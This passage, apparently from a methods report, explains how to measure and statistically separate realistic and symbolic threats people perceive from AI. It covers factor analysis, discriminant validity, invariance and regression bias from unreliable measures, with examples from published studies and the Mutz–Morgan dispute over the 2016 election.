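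Before the survey goes out, the researchers should ask a few people to explain in their own words what they took each item to mean. Krägeloh reports that the team behind the attitude inventory held no formal interviews of this kind. An interviewer could easily catch a misreading like the father's, which would be nearly impossible to detect in the survey data. The ten items should appear in random order so that realistic threats don't always come first. Any general question about concern should come before these items, because rating ten possible losses may make people more concerned.

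## Checking that the answers distinguish the two kinds

An analyst can always calculate one average for five realistic items and another for five symbolic ones, even if respondents answered all ten from a single feeling about AI. The averages are worth reporting separately only if the scales have *discriminant validity*, which is evidence that they measure different things.

Several things can make answers to two sets of items correlate so strongly that the sets can't be told apart. The most obvious is a person's general attitude to AI, which can raise or lower their answers to every item. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which raises their score on every item where agreement indicates perceived threat. Shared wording has a similar effect. If ten items have the same stem and answer options, a tired respondent may choose "minor threat" for all ten.

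High reliability doesn't show that people's answers distinguish one kind of threat from another. Zhou and colleagues' sets of items on three threats from medical AI had reliabilities of 0.92 (privacy), 0.83 (neglect of the patient's particulars) and 0.82 (jobs), so people answered the items within each set consistently. They would have done so even if every item had recorded the same dislike of medical AI.

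### Exploratory factor analysis

Exploratory factor analysis looks for a small number of factors that could account for the correlations between all the items. The analyst doesn't specify which items belong together. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors that account for more variation than those from the random data. The factor analysis should also allow the factors to correlate, since people who perceive one kind of threat tend to perceive the other.

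If respondents distinguish the two kinds, the realistic items will load on one factor and the symbolic items on another, as the COVID-19 items did. An item that loads on both needs rewording. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety*, a study of students at a Chinese university, found three factors among both domestic and international students: perceived threat of replacement by AI, optimism about AI, and anxiety about employment. But among the international students, one threat item loaded 0.54 on threat and 0.37 on anxiety, so for them it partly measured anxiety about employment.

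The data can also show that respondents don't make a distinction the researchers drew. Kieslich and colleagues first treated perceiving something and identifying it as separate functions of AI. The 304 people in their pre-test could not tell the two apart, so the final scale combines them as "recognition".

Exploratory factor analysis can't show what the factors it finds represent. Two factors in a threat battery might be realistic and symbolic threat, but they might equally be losses to oneself and losses to everybody, or items that people found easy and items that confused them. The analysis also can't find a dimension that the items don't cover. Because the analyst chooses the number of factors after seeing the data, the result needs to be tested on new respondents.

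### Comparing models

Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether the answers distinguish the two kinds of threat. The analyst specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, then calculates how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which no items are related, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The RMSEA measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and the SRMR measures the typical gap between the observed and predicted correlations. Lower is better for both, and 0.08 is a common upper limit.

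For a threat battery, the first step is to compare a one-factor model with a model that has two correlated factors. The one-factor model is equivalent to a two-factor model in which the factors correlate perfectly, so the comparison tests whether that correlation is below 1. With enough respondents, almost any difference from 1 will be statistically significant. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compared the two models on six items about support for military AI, three on non-lethal uses and three on lethal ones. Both models fitted the answers from 7,903 people acceptably. The second factor improved the fit only marginally, but the improvement was highly significant (a chi-square difference of 52).

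*Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) reports a much larger difference from only 249 users of AI companions. The two factors correlated strongly, at 0.77, but the chi-square difference in favour of keeping them separate was 257. This statistic grows with sample size, and per respondent it was more than a hundred times as large as in the military study. The two-factor model fit clearly better than the merged one, but still not especially well (a CFI of 0.94 and an RMSEA of 0.098).

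A bifactor model links every item to a general factor, which represents the overall attitude, and to a factor for its own set of items, which represents what is specific to that threat. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) compared all three kinds of model for the perceived danger of robots, using the AIC, an index of fit on which lower is better. The one-factor model scored 5,473, the four-factor model 5,176 and the bifactor model 5,155. The total score had a reliability of 0.97, and the general factor accounted for 0.86 of this, or nearly nine-tenths. So the four dimensions improved the fit, but a person's total score mostly reflected how dangerous they found robots overall.

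The same could easily be true of a threat battery for AI. In that case the two averages would mostly measure the same thing, however well the two-factor model fitted. Analysts should still be cautious when a bifactor model fits better, because these models are flexible and often fit better for that reason alone. The model also doesn't show what the general factor represents. It could be a general attitude to AI, a habit of agreeing or the effect of a shared answer format. To find out which, the survey needs some items where disagreement indicates threat, and a separate scale of attitudes to AI.

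### Two calculations

The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* (HTMT) is a simpler check, which compares the correlations across the two sets of items with those inside each set. Suppose that the realistic items correlate at 0.50 with one another on average, the symbolic items at 0.55, and items from different sets at 0.45. Then

HTMT = 0.45 / √(0.50 × 0.55) ≈ 0.86

A ratio near 1 would mean that an item about income is about as closely related to items about art and friendship as to the other items about tangible losses. Researchers usually want a ratio below 0.85, though some accept anything below 0.90 for concepts that are close in meaning. The example falls between these cut-offs, so whether the battery passes depends on which one the analyst chose, ideally before seeing the data. If items from different sets had correlated at 0.44 on average instead of 0.45, the ratio would have been 0.84,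 below both cut-offs. Few surveys can measure an average correlation that precisely, so it is better to report the ratio with its margin of error than to declare a pass or fail.

Answering habits push the ratio up. If a habit of agreeing had added 0.10 to every correlation in the example, the ratio without it would have been 0.35 / √(0.40 × 0.45), or about 0.82. Researchers can't detect this inflation from HTMT, or tell which items are causing the overlap.

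The second calculation corrects the correlation between two scales for their unreliability. Random error weakens correlations, so two imperfect scales can look more distinct than the things they measure. Dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities removes this effect. For the two threat scores in the first COVID-19 study, the result is:

0.45 / √(0.77 × 0.85) ≈ 0.56

Realistic and symbolic threats from the pandemic were therefore related but clearly different. HTMT estimates roughly the same quantity from the individual items, so an analyst can loosely compare 0.56 with its cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.90.

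Two studies of machines report the figures needed for the same calculation. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues asked 311 Americans to rate five statements about realistic threats from robots, such as job losses, and five about threats to human identity and uniqueness. Gabbiadini and colleagues adapted the same scales to AI and gave them to 138 people, nearly all Italian, who had just watched a nine-second video of a basketball shot. The last column of the table converts each corrected correlation into the share of people who would score above average on one threat and below average on the other if the scores followed a bell curve.

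| Study | Source of the threat | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | High on one threat, low on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 scale, first study | The pandemic | 0.45 | 0.56 | 31% |
| Yogeeswaran and colleagues | Robots | 0.65 | 0.75 | 23% |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues | AI | 0.80 | 0.95 | 10% |

By this measure, Americans in 2016 distinguished the two threats posed by robots fairly well, while the Italian participants hardly distinguished the two threats posed by AI. The Italian sample was small, and sampling error alone could put the observed correlation anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.86, but even 0.73 is well above the American figure.

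General AI attitude doesn't seem to explain much of the overlap. The Italian participants completed an attitude scale before the video, and those with more positive attitudes perceived less threat of both kinds (correlations of −0.50 and −0.49). If attitude explained all of the overlap, the two threats would be uncorrelated among people with the same attitude. Based on the published figures, holding attitude constant lowers the correlation only from 0.80 to about 0.74. The attitude scale is imperfect, but most of the overlap must come from something else. Possible explanations are the shared agree-disagree format and that participants really did see the two losses as linked.

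A high correlation also doesn't prove that the two threats have the same causes. Telling people that AI had made the video raised average identity threat from 3.53 to 4.20 on a seven-point scale, but had no significant effect on realistic threat. This only hints at a difference, because two effects of similar size can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

### Invariance

A battery that separates the two threats in one group may fail in another. Tests of *measurement invariance* check whether the items work in the same way across groups, in four steps of increasing strictness:

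- *configural*: the same items belong to the same factors in each group
- *metric*: the loadings are equal too, so analysts can compare how strongly a threat relates to other things, such as support for regulation
- *scalar*: people who perceive the same amount of threat also give the same average answer to each item, so analysts can compare the groups' average scores
- *strict*: the random error in each item is equal as well

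Most headline claims about group differences depend on the scalar step. Suppose a poll finds more symbolic threat among Republicans than among Democrats. If "the beliefs you live by" makes Republicans think of their church and Democrats think of nothing in particular, the item could produce that gap even if both groups are equally troubled by AI. Scores may also differ between countries because a translator chose a word for "threat" that sounds more alarming than the original. Comparisons over time are difficult because AI itself changes. People who rated the threat from "AI" in 2021 had never used ChatGPT, so a higher score today could mean that people are more worried about the same thing or that they have a different thing in mind.

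*Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* tested a scale of acceptance and fear on 576 Chinese chatbot users. The scale passed all four steps across rare and frequent users, so the two groups' fear scores are comparable. However, the subscales were short, with reliabilities of only 0.54 to 0.74, and such noisy measures can hide real differences between groups. A failure might look like the item about AI and jobs that partly measured anxiety among international students. In that case, comparing the two groups' average threat scores would be risky without a further test or a version of the score that leaves the item out.

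A scale can pass every step of invariance testing without measuring what its name suggests. For example, ten items that measured only dislike of AI would pass if they measured it the same way in both parties.

### One feeling or poorly chosen items?

Several studies have found that answers about AI threats form a single factor. Kieslich and colleagues developed the Threats of AI scale in Germany, where the answers fitted four factors, one for each function of AI. When researchers in China translated the scale and ran an exploratory analysis of answers from 654 people, they found one factor in each of its three versions, accounting for 71 to 74 per cent of the variation. The researchers then tested the one-factor model on another 1,483 people and judged it acceptable.

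The fit was worse than that verdict suggests. The CFI was 0.93 or 0.94, but the RMSEA was between 0.116 and 0.121, well above the team's own limit of 0.08. The team suggested that people in eastern cultures think more holistically, or that AI was still too new in China for people to distinguish its functions. The wording offers a simpler explanation. In two of the items on loans, participants rated how threatening it is for AI to "detect" the probability of a default and to "record" it. They rated 36 items of this kind, whereas each German respondent had rated only the 12 for one field. In any case, the scale is about the functions of AI, so finding a single factor in it is little evidence about whether people distinguish realistic from symbolic threat.

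*Who Fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?* is more relevant because its items covered both jobs and human autonomy but still formed one dimension. Negative attitudes to AI were among the main predictors of the total score, which is consistent with people answering from a general dislike of AI. Perceived threat to employment was also among the main predictors, which suggests that concrete worries about work contributed too.

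A single factor like this could have three explanations. People may have one feeling about AI and express it in every answer. The items may produce the factor because they mix the two kinds of loss, share a format or are all about fear. Or the feelings may be separate but the losses happen together. A journalist whose newspaper replaces her with a program loses her salary and her vocation at the same time. In a survey of people like her, answers about the two losses would be highly correlated, even though each person could explain the difference. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) notes that the two threats also rise and fall together in correlational studies of human groups, and that this may be why those studies disagree about which one matters more.

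Factor analysis assumes that answers to each item reflect an underlying quantity. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* rejects that assumption for identity threat, which it treats as a set of separate experiences. The same argument applies to realistic threat. A clerk may fear for her job without fearing human extinction, so a weak correlation between the two items would not be a defect in either. An analyst should therefore not delete "the survival of the human race" from a battery merely because it loads weakly, since keeping only the items that correlate best can itself produce a single factor.

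Other studies have separated concerns about AI, though mostly along different lines. The AI Anxiety Scale has separate factors for fear of losing one's job, anxiety about learning to use AI, fear of malfunction or misuse, and fear of humanlike machines. *Curriculum satisfaction and pre-service teachers' social–emotional competencies* reports that a confirmatory analysis of the Turkish version supported these four factors with acceptable fit and reliabilities from 0.88 to 0.95. This shows that people can distinguish a tangible loss from unease about humanlike machines, but such unease differs from feeling that humans have lost what makes them special. *The Four Artificial Intelligence Apprehension Scales* found three dimensions among 559 British adults: malice, undesirability and unpredictability. Any of these could accompany either kind of threat. The model of threat, optimism and anxiety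 among students at the Chinese university fitted well (a CFI of 0.97 and an RMSEA of 0.066), but it separates one tangible threat from people's feelings about it.

On this evidence, people don't always treat AI as a single threat, and the one-factor results can't establish that realistic and symbolic threats from AI are the same. But the scales that come closest to this distinction have correlated at 0.75 to 0.95 after correction, and an analyst can't assume that a new battery will do better. A split survey would help show why. Half the respondents could rate all ten items in one grid, while the other half answered the two sets at different points in the questionnaire and in different formats. If the correlation were much lower in the second group, the grid would be responsible for part of the correlation in the first.

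### Looking for groups of people

Factor analysis identifies dimensions along which everyone varies, while *latent profile analysis* identifies groups of people who answer in similar patterns. The latter is called latent class analysis when the answers are categories instead of continuous scores. It could reveal one group that, like the translator, scores high on realistic threat and low on symbolic threat, and another that, like the cabinetmaker, shows the reverse. A correlation across the whole sample could easily hide two such small groups.

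In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied latent class analysis to the answers of 5,255 Americans in a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. Six questions measured concern about particular problems, including job loss and reduced human connection, and three covered excitement, trust and regulation. The analysis produced four classes.

| Class | Share of adults | Typical answer to the six concern questions |
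|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No dominant answer, but many "not too" or "not at all concerned" |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |

The groups' typical answers run from "somewhat" to "very" to "extremely" on all six questions, which suggests that the groups differ in their level of concern, although the researchers argue that they differ in kind. No group was alarmed about jobs but relaxed about human connection, or the reverse. Answers about job loss were more closely associated with answers about human connection than with those about any of the other four problems. This is some evidence against a sharp division between realistic and symbolic threat, but it comes from only one item for each, and "reduced human connection" could mean loneliness, which is a harm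 to health.

The classes don't follow the level of concern in one respect. The Moderate Skeptics were the most inclined to think that humans drive better than AI, ahead of the Extreme Alarm class. Rafe and his colleagues attribute this to distrust, which an analysis of concern alone would not have shown.

The number of classes was partly a matter of judgement. The main statistical criterion kept improving up to seven classes, the most the researchers tried, and they rejected five because one class would have contained only 1.5 per cent of the sample. The method also assumes that, within a class, people's answers to one question are unrelated to their answers to the others, and this failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The failures fell into two blocks, one for the six concern questions, which shared a five-point format, and one for the other three. Shared wording can therefore create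 classes as well as factors.

The classes may differ partly for reasons unrelated to AI. People in Extreme Alarm also rated speeding, drunk driving and four other road hazards as more serious than any other class did. They may worry more about hazards in general, or they may prefer strong answers. A few questions about unrelated dangers are an easy way to measure this tendency in an AI survey.

Republicans and Democrats had similar patterns of answers, with an average similarity of 0.96 on an index where 1 is identical. But the lowest value was 0.79, below the researchers' threshold of 0.85, so at least one part of the pattern did not match well between the parties.

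To find people who perceive only one kind of threat, a study would need several items of each kind. It would also need to find one class of respondents higher on realistic threat and another higher on symbolic threat. If the classes were simply low, medium and high on both, the analyst would learn little more than from a single scale of concern.

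## Estimating which kind of threat predicts concern

An analyst who has a score for each kind of threat will usually want to know which one better predicts how concerned people are about AI. The standard method is a regression, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that comes closest to people's reported concern:

concern = a + b₁ × realistic threat + b₂ × symbolic threat + error

Researchers can predict support for a policy instead of concern, and they usually add age, education and political views as predictors. The coefficient b₁ estimates how much more concerned people are who score one point higher on realistic threat but the same on symbolic threat. To compare scales of different lengths, researchers often rescale every score to have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary) of 1. A coefficient of 0.30 then means that people one standard deviation higher on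 one threat, but equal on the other, are 0.30 standard deviations more concerned.

*Incremental variance* is the additional share of the variation in concern that a threat score explains when added to a model that already includes the other predictors. To find it for symbolic threat, the analyst fits the model without that score, refits it with the score, and subtracts the share explained by the first model from the share explained by the second.

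The two threats may overlap so much that neither adds much to the other in predicting concern. Suppose each correlates at 0.50 with concern and they correlate at 0.80 with each other, as they did in the Italian study of an AI-made video. Either threat alone explains 25 per cent of the variance in concern, but the two together explain only 28 per cent. Whichever threat the analyst adds second contributes about 3 points, and 22 points could be attributed to either. When a published analysis enters the threats in steps, the first can look dominant just because it was entered first. The overlap also makes the coefficients less precise, so a study needs nearly three times as many respondents to reach the same precision as it would if the threats were unrelated.

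The pattern is different when the two threats have opposite associations with an attitude. In the second COVID-19 study, realistic threat was associated with more support for distancing rules and symbolic threat with less. Based on the published correlations, realistic threat alone explained 12 per cent of the differences in support and symbolic threat alone explained 4 per cent. Together they explained 25 per cent, because leaving out either threat had partly hidden the effect of the other.

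### How a noisy question creates a false effect

Regression treats each score as if it contained no random error. When the measure of one threat contains more error than the measure of the other, regression can show an effect that doesn't exist.

Suppose that only realistic threat makes people concerned, so its true coefficient is 0.60 and the coefficient for symbolic threat is zero. The true levels of the two perceived threats correlate at 0.60, so symbolic threat correlates with concern at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, only because people who perceive one threat tend to perceive the other. A survey measures realistic threat with one poll item (reliability 0.60) and symbolic threat with a good scale (reliability 0.85). For simplicity, assume that the answers about concern contain no random error.

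Random error shrinks each correlation by the square root of the reliability of every noisy measure in it:

- poll item and concern: 0.60 × √0.60 = 0.465
- symbolic scale and concern: 0.36 × √0.85 = 0.332
- poll item and symbolic scale: 0.60 × √(0.60 × 0.85) = 0.428

With two predictors, each coefficient is that predictor's correlation with the outcome, minus the part that runs through the other predictor, divided by 1 minus the squared correlation between the two:

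realistic = (0.465 − 0.428 × 0.332) / (1 − 0.428²) ≈ 0.40

symbolic = (0.332 − 0.428 × 0.465) / (1 − 0.428²) ≈ 0.16

The regression understates the real effect by a third and shows a second effect that does not exist. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the false coefficient is about 0.031, so its t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) is about 5.3. Researchers usually call anything above 2 statistically significant. Adding the symbolic scale also raises the explained variance from 21.6 to 23.8 per cent, so a researcher could truthfully report that symbolic threat "adds to the prediction of concern".

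The error arises because people who give the same answer to a noisy item don't all perceive the same amount of realistic threat. The symbolic scale helps to identify which of them perceive more, and the regression credits it with the difference. If R is the reliability of the realistic measure and S that of the symbolic one, the false coefficient in this example is

0.60 × 0.60 × √S × (1 − R) / (1 − 0.60² × R × S)

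This is zero only if R is 1. A better symbolic scale makes the false effect larger, and a larger sample makes it look more certain. With 10,000 people, the t-value would be about 17.

The next table keeps the same true effects (0.60 and zero) and changes only the quality of the measures.

| Reliability, realistic measure | Reliability, symbolic measure | Estimated realistic effect | Estimated symbolic effect | t-value of symbolic effect, 1,000 people |
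|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 5.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 2.2 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 1.8 |

The bias favors whichever threat is measured more reliably. If only symbolic threat mattered, and the survey measured it with the poll item and realistic threat with the good scale, the regression would give 0.40 for symbolic threat and a false 0.16 for realistic threat. If both threats mattered equally, with true coefficients of 0.40, using the poll item for realistic threat would give estimates of 0.30 for realistic and 0.46 for symbolic threat. Swapping the reliabilities would swap the estimates. Two survey teams studying the same public could therefore publish opposite conclusions if each measured a different threat more reliably.

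Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed how common this problem is likely to be. Their introductory example is the link between ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise in hot weather. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Ice cream sales still appeared to have a statistically significant link to deaths in 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions that controlled for those ratings.

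They consider 0.40 fairly typical for a single item in psychology, so the example poll item above is better than many. At 0.40, the estimates would be 0.30 for realistic threat and 0.23 for symbolic threat, and a reader might well conclude the two mattered almost equally.

Researchers often argue that two things must be distinct because each predicts an outcome while the other is in the model. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often this would happen with two noisy measures of the same thing. With reliabilities of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and 300 respondents, both measures were significant more than 65 per cent of the time. So if the two threat scales have failed the tests of discriminant validity, a regression in which both predict concern doesn't show that they measure different things. They also address another common mistake, which is to conclude that one measure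 is the better predictor because it is significant and the other isn't. Even with perfect measures, the two coefficients may be almost equal, so researchers should test the difference between them.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to measure both threats with scales of similar length and quality, as in the ten-item draft battery for AI, so that neither is measured better than the other. But if both scales are poor, the false effect remains. It is still 0.13 when both reliabilities are 0.60, and even at 0.85 it is just large enough to be significant with 1,000 people.

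A latent-variable model uses the correlations between the items of each scale to estimate how much random error the scale contains, and then estimates the effects of the underlying threats instead of those of the observed scores. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this method with ordinary regression, using data from 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 kinds of behaviour. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, in nearly the same sense. Yet the two versions of a trait seemed to predict many kinds of behaviour independently in the ordinary regressions, and almost never did in the latent-variable models.

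These models need several items per threat, and they assume that errors are random, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can still bias the estimates. They also can't separate threats that barely differ. If the corrected correlation between the two threats is 0.95, as in the Italian data, the standard errors are about three times as large as they would be for unrelated threats. The results will then often be inconclusive about which threat matters, which correctly reflects the data.

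When a survey measures a threat with only one item, analysts can't estimate that item's reliability from the survey itself. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation over a range of assumed reliabilities. This is the result for the original example, with the symbolic scale's reliability fixed at 0.85.

| Assumed reliability of the poll item | Corrected realistic effect | Corrected symbolic effect |
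|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | −0.13 |

An analyst who found this pattern would have to report that the symbolic effect depends on the poll item being quite reliable. If the item is as noisy as many single items, the effect may be zero or negative. An effect that stayed clearly positive even at a reliability of 0.5 would deserve much more confidence.

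Correcting for unreliability can also strengthen a symbolic effect. In the second COVID-19 study, the realistic scale was less reliable than the symbolic scale (0.73 against 0.86), which pushed the estimate for symbolic threat upwards and hid part of its negative effect. Based on the published figures, correction changes the standardized effect of symbolic threat on support for distancing rules from −0.38 to −0.52, so unequal reliability does not explain the finding.

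### Busing and the choice of items

Better measurement can't settle which items belong to which threat, and two older disputes show how much depends on that decision. In the busing dispute, regressions by Sears and his colleagues seemed to favour symbolic racism over self-interest. When Bobo repeated the analysis on 873 white respondents from 1972, the coefficients for the self-interest measures (having a child in public school, living where busing was under way or rumoured, and having white neighbourhood schools) ranged from 0.00 to 0.06, compared with 0.21 for political conservatism and 0.20 for the eight-item intolerance scale.

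Bobo argued that this comparison was unfair because the intolerance scale contained items about group conflict. If all eight items reflected a single prejudice acquired in childhood, they should form one factor, or the different parts of the scale should at least predict opposition about equally well. They did neither. When he replaced the scale with its parts, the coefficient was 0.20 for the belief that civil rights leaders were pushing too fast, 0.10 for opposition to government action on fair treatment, and 0.01 for support for segregation. In data from 1976, a measure that combined the "too fast" item with dislike of black militants had a coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.07 for support for segregation and 0.04 for dislike of black people in general.

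Unequal reliability doesn't easily explain these results, because the "too fast" measure in 1972 was a single item and still outperformed a three-item scale that was probably less noisy. A more serious problem is that the item resembles the outcome. Someone who says civil rights leaders are moving too fast has come close to saying "I oppose policies like busing", whatever the reason. Bobo's other perceived-threat items, on whether black people's actions had been violent or had hurt their cause, predicted almost nothing (0.03). He suggested that white people were reacting to the pace and implications of change rather than to the movement's methods. This is plausible, but he seems to have arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

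A defender of symbolic racism theory could reply that "pushing too fast" is prejudice in respectable language, because people no longer feel free to state it bluntly. Bobo answered that such self-censorship would have to be remarkably selective, and that a simpler explanation was that people were worried about change and the distribution of resources. He argued that actual exposure to busing mattered so little because it is related more to whether people act than to what they think. As indirect support, he cited a study of the Boston antibusing movement in which a high proportion of the people surveyed were parents with children in school.

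### Status threat or economic hardship in 2016?

A similar dispute followed the 2016 US presidential election. Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, challenged the popular theory that Donald Trump won because people left behind by the economy turned to him. Using interviews with the same Americans in October 2012 and October 2016, she tested whether people whose circumstances or attitudes had changed also changed their preference between the parties' candidates. Her fixed-effects model compared each person with their earlier self, which rules out explanations based on characteristics that stayed the same.

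Changes in household income, job loss and people's ratings of their own finances had no detectable effect on preferences. An increase in social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality, predicted a shift towards Trump. So did changes in how close people felt to each candidate on trade, immigration and China. Mutz took these as signs that white Americans felt a threat to their dominance at home and to their country's dominance abroad. The panel had no direct measure of racial status threat, so her interpretation relied on those items as proxies.

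She also used a separate survey to study why people without a college degree were more likely to support Trump. *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (Morgan, 2018) reproduced this analysis with her data. After adjustment for background and party, people without a degree were 8.4 percentage points more likely to favour Trump over Hillary Clinton. Adding her economic measures reduced the gap only to 7.1 points, while adding her status threat measures reduced it to 0.6.

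Morgan then moved support for free trade, and a question on whether China was an opportunity or a threat to "our jobs and security", from status threat to material interests, where he also put ratings of the national economy. He put immigration, isolationism and terrorism in a mixed category of material interests and foreign policy. The material items now cut the gap from 8.4 to 4.4 points, and adding the mixed items cut it to 2.0. The remaining status threat items alone also cut it to 2.0, and Morgan called the contest "probably a tie".

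In the panel data, his seven material measures explained 8.5 per cent of the changes in how people felt about the candidates, compared with 3.5 per cent for immigration attitudes and social dominance orientation. He also noted that only 51 voters in the panel had switched parties, almost equally in each direction. That was too few for a fixed-effects model of the vote, and he found that her code fitted an ordinary regression instead.

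In *Response to Morgan*, Mutz (2018) replied that the new grouping produced his result and that decades of research contradicted it. She argued that views on trade hardly depend on a person's own industry or skills, and that views on immigration depend much more on culture than on competition for work. She also found it odd that Trump's supporters tended to oppose a stronger safety net if material interests drove them. Finally, she argued that ratings of the national economy mostly reflect which party a person supports. This last point weakens Morgan's panel result, because the economy rating alone explained 7.9 per cent of the changes, while none of his other material measures explained more than 1.7 per cent by itself. In *continuing discussion of status threat and presidential elections* (2019), Morgan argued that Mutz's main coefficients, read correctly, could not have supported her article.

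The evidence favours Mutz on personal hardship. But a concern that isn't about one's own finances need not be symbolic. A retired teacher with a safe pension who fears that Chinese competition will destroy factory jobs perceives a realistic threat to the nation. Mutz cites evidence that people judge trade by its perceived effect on the whole country. The question about China mentions jobs and security, which are tangible goods, so it counts as realistic under threat theory even if dislike of foreigners influences the answers. Mutz told the *New York Times* that the threat was much more "symbolic" than economic, but her data support the narrower claim that changes in people's own finances didn't move their votes. Fiorina (2024) remarked about the exchange that one scholar may treat as economic a variable that another treats as cultural.

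Many items in polls about AI could be classified as either realistic or symbolic threats. The classification of "AI companies have too much power", for example, depends on whether the analyst takes power to mean material control or standing. Analysts should therefore report where they put each disputed item and show the regression with that item in the other group and with it left out. These checks show whether the conclusion depends on the classification.

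The exchange also shows why a coefficient can't explain a trend. People who became more hostile to immigration between 2012 and 2016 moved towards the Republican candidate, but the public as a whole became more favourable to immigration, so Mutz concluded that the issue lost Trump more support than it gained him. Similarly, symbolic threat could strongly predict who is concerned about AI without having contributed to a rise in concern. To show that it had contributed, an analyst would need to find that symbolic threat itself had increased.

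### What studies of AI have found

Few AI studies run a regression close to the one at the start of this section, and most predict willingness to use AI instead of concern about it. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption* (Pye, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 201 psychology professionals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) about how far they intended to use generative AI in clinical work. The researchers recruited them through social media, conferences and personal contacts between March and July 2025. The study measured two forms of identity threat, one to professional capabilities, such as control over clinical decisions and the ability to provide effective care, and one to a person's sense of self.

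A latent-variable model with perceived usefulness, ease of use and the influence of colleagues explained 78.3 per cent of the variance in intention. Adding either threat raised this to 78.7 per cent. When the researchers added the threats separately, the coefficients were −0.20 for the threat to capabilities and −0.16 for the threat to self, both statistically significant. When they entered the two together, the coefficients shrank to −0.16 and −0.06, and neither was significant. The two threats passed the usual test of distinctness, with a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of 0.77, but they overlapped too much for a sample of this size to separate their effects.

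An increase of 0.4 points seems very small for a coefficient of −0.20. Threat probably explains some of what the first model attributed to other predictors, since the coefficient for colleagues' influence dropped from 0.21 to 0.07. Perceived usefulness also left little else to explain. Its ratio with intention was 0.88, so asking whether a tool is useful is nearly the same as asking whether someone would use it. If psychologists who feel threatened by AI play down its usefulness, controlling for usefulness will also hide part of the effect of threat. The 0.4 points measure what identity threat adds to the other predictors, which is not the same as its overall importance. The study compares two forms of identity threat with each other, so it can't show whether realistic or symbolic threat matters more.

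*Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* comes nearer to that comparison. It surveyed employees in three waves and found that those who saw a greater risk of AI replacing their occupations withdrew more from their work, for instance by putting in less effort. Greater job insecurity, weaker professional identity and less meaningful work all helped explain this, so both kinds of threat seem to play a part. The links were weaker among employees who felt confident about mastering new technology. However, withdrawing from work is not the same as being concerned about AI, and a worker may well withdraw for all three reasons at once.

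*Defending Human Identity*, a conference poster by Wang (2026), reports ten studies on the zero-sum belief that whatever humans or AI gain, the other must lose. According to Wang, this belief causes aversion to AI by making it seem more of a threat to human identity. People then defend themselves by denying that AI is competent or refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior and when humans and AI shared the task, and weaker when the task was dangerous.

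Competition is usually linked to realistic threat, as in realistic group conflict theory, which starts from a belief that two groups compete. Here, that belief seems to work through symbolic threat instead. The weaker effect for dangerous tasks makes sense, because people gain safety when a machine takes over bomb disposal, and few would regret losing it as a human skill. But the published abstract gives no effect sizes and mentions only the threat to identity. If the studies didn't also measure realistic threat, some of the effect attributed to identity may come from fear for jobs or income, since the two threats usually rise together.

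None of these projects shows which kind of threat better predicts concern across a whole country. That would take a national probability sample, matched scales for the two threats, and a single model of concern that includes both and corrects for measurement error. The Pew survey that Rafe and colleagues analysed had a national sample, but it had only one question on job loss and one on human connection, so such a comparison would require strong assumptions about how reliable those two questions were.

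### Threat as justification

All these regressions model concern as an effect of perceived threat, but the influence could run the other way. When an interviewer asks for an opinion, a person who already dislikes AI may mention jobs or human dignity because these are respectable reasons. In the Italian study, general attitude to AI correlated with each threat at about −0.50. If attitude also correlated with concern at −0.70, threat and concern would correlate at 0.35 even if neither affected the other.

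The election dispute offers the clearest warning. Mutz cites research showing that when a new party takes power, supporters of both sides change their view of the national economy almost overnight, though the economy has hardly changed. Ratings of the economy were among the strongest predictors in her original study, but she discounted them because people adjust them to fit their choice of candidate. Morgan responded that the same could be true of social dominance orientation, since voters might adopt attitudes that suited the candidate they had already chosen. He was right to ask for the same standard for both. A researcher studying attitudes to AI who treats answers about jobs as excuses, but answers about human uniqueness as sincere, has decided in advance which threat predicts concern.

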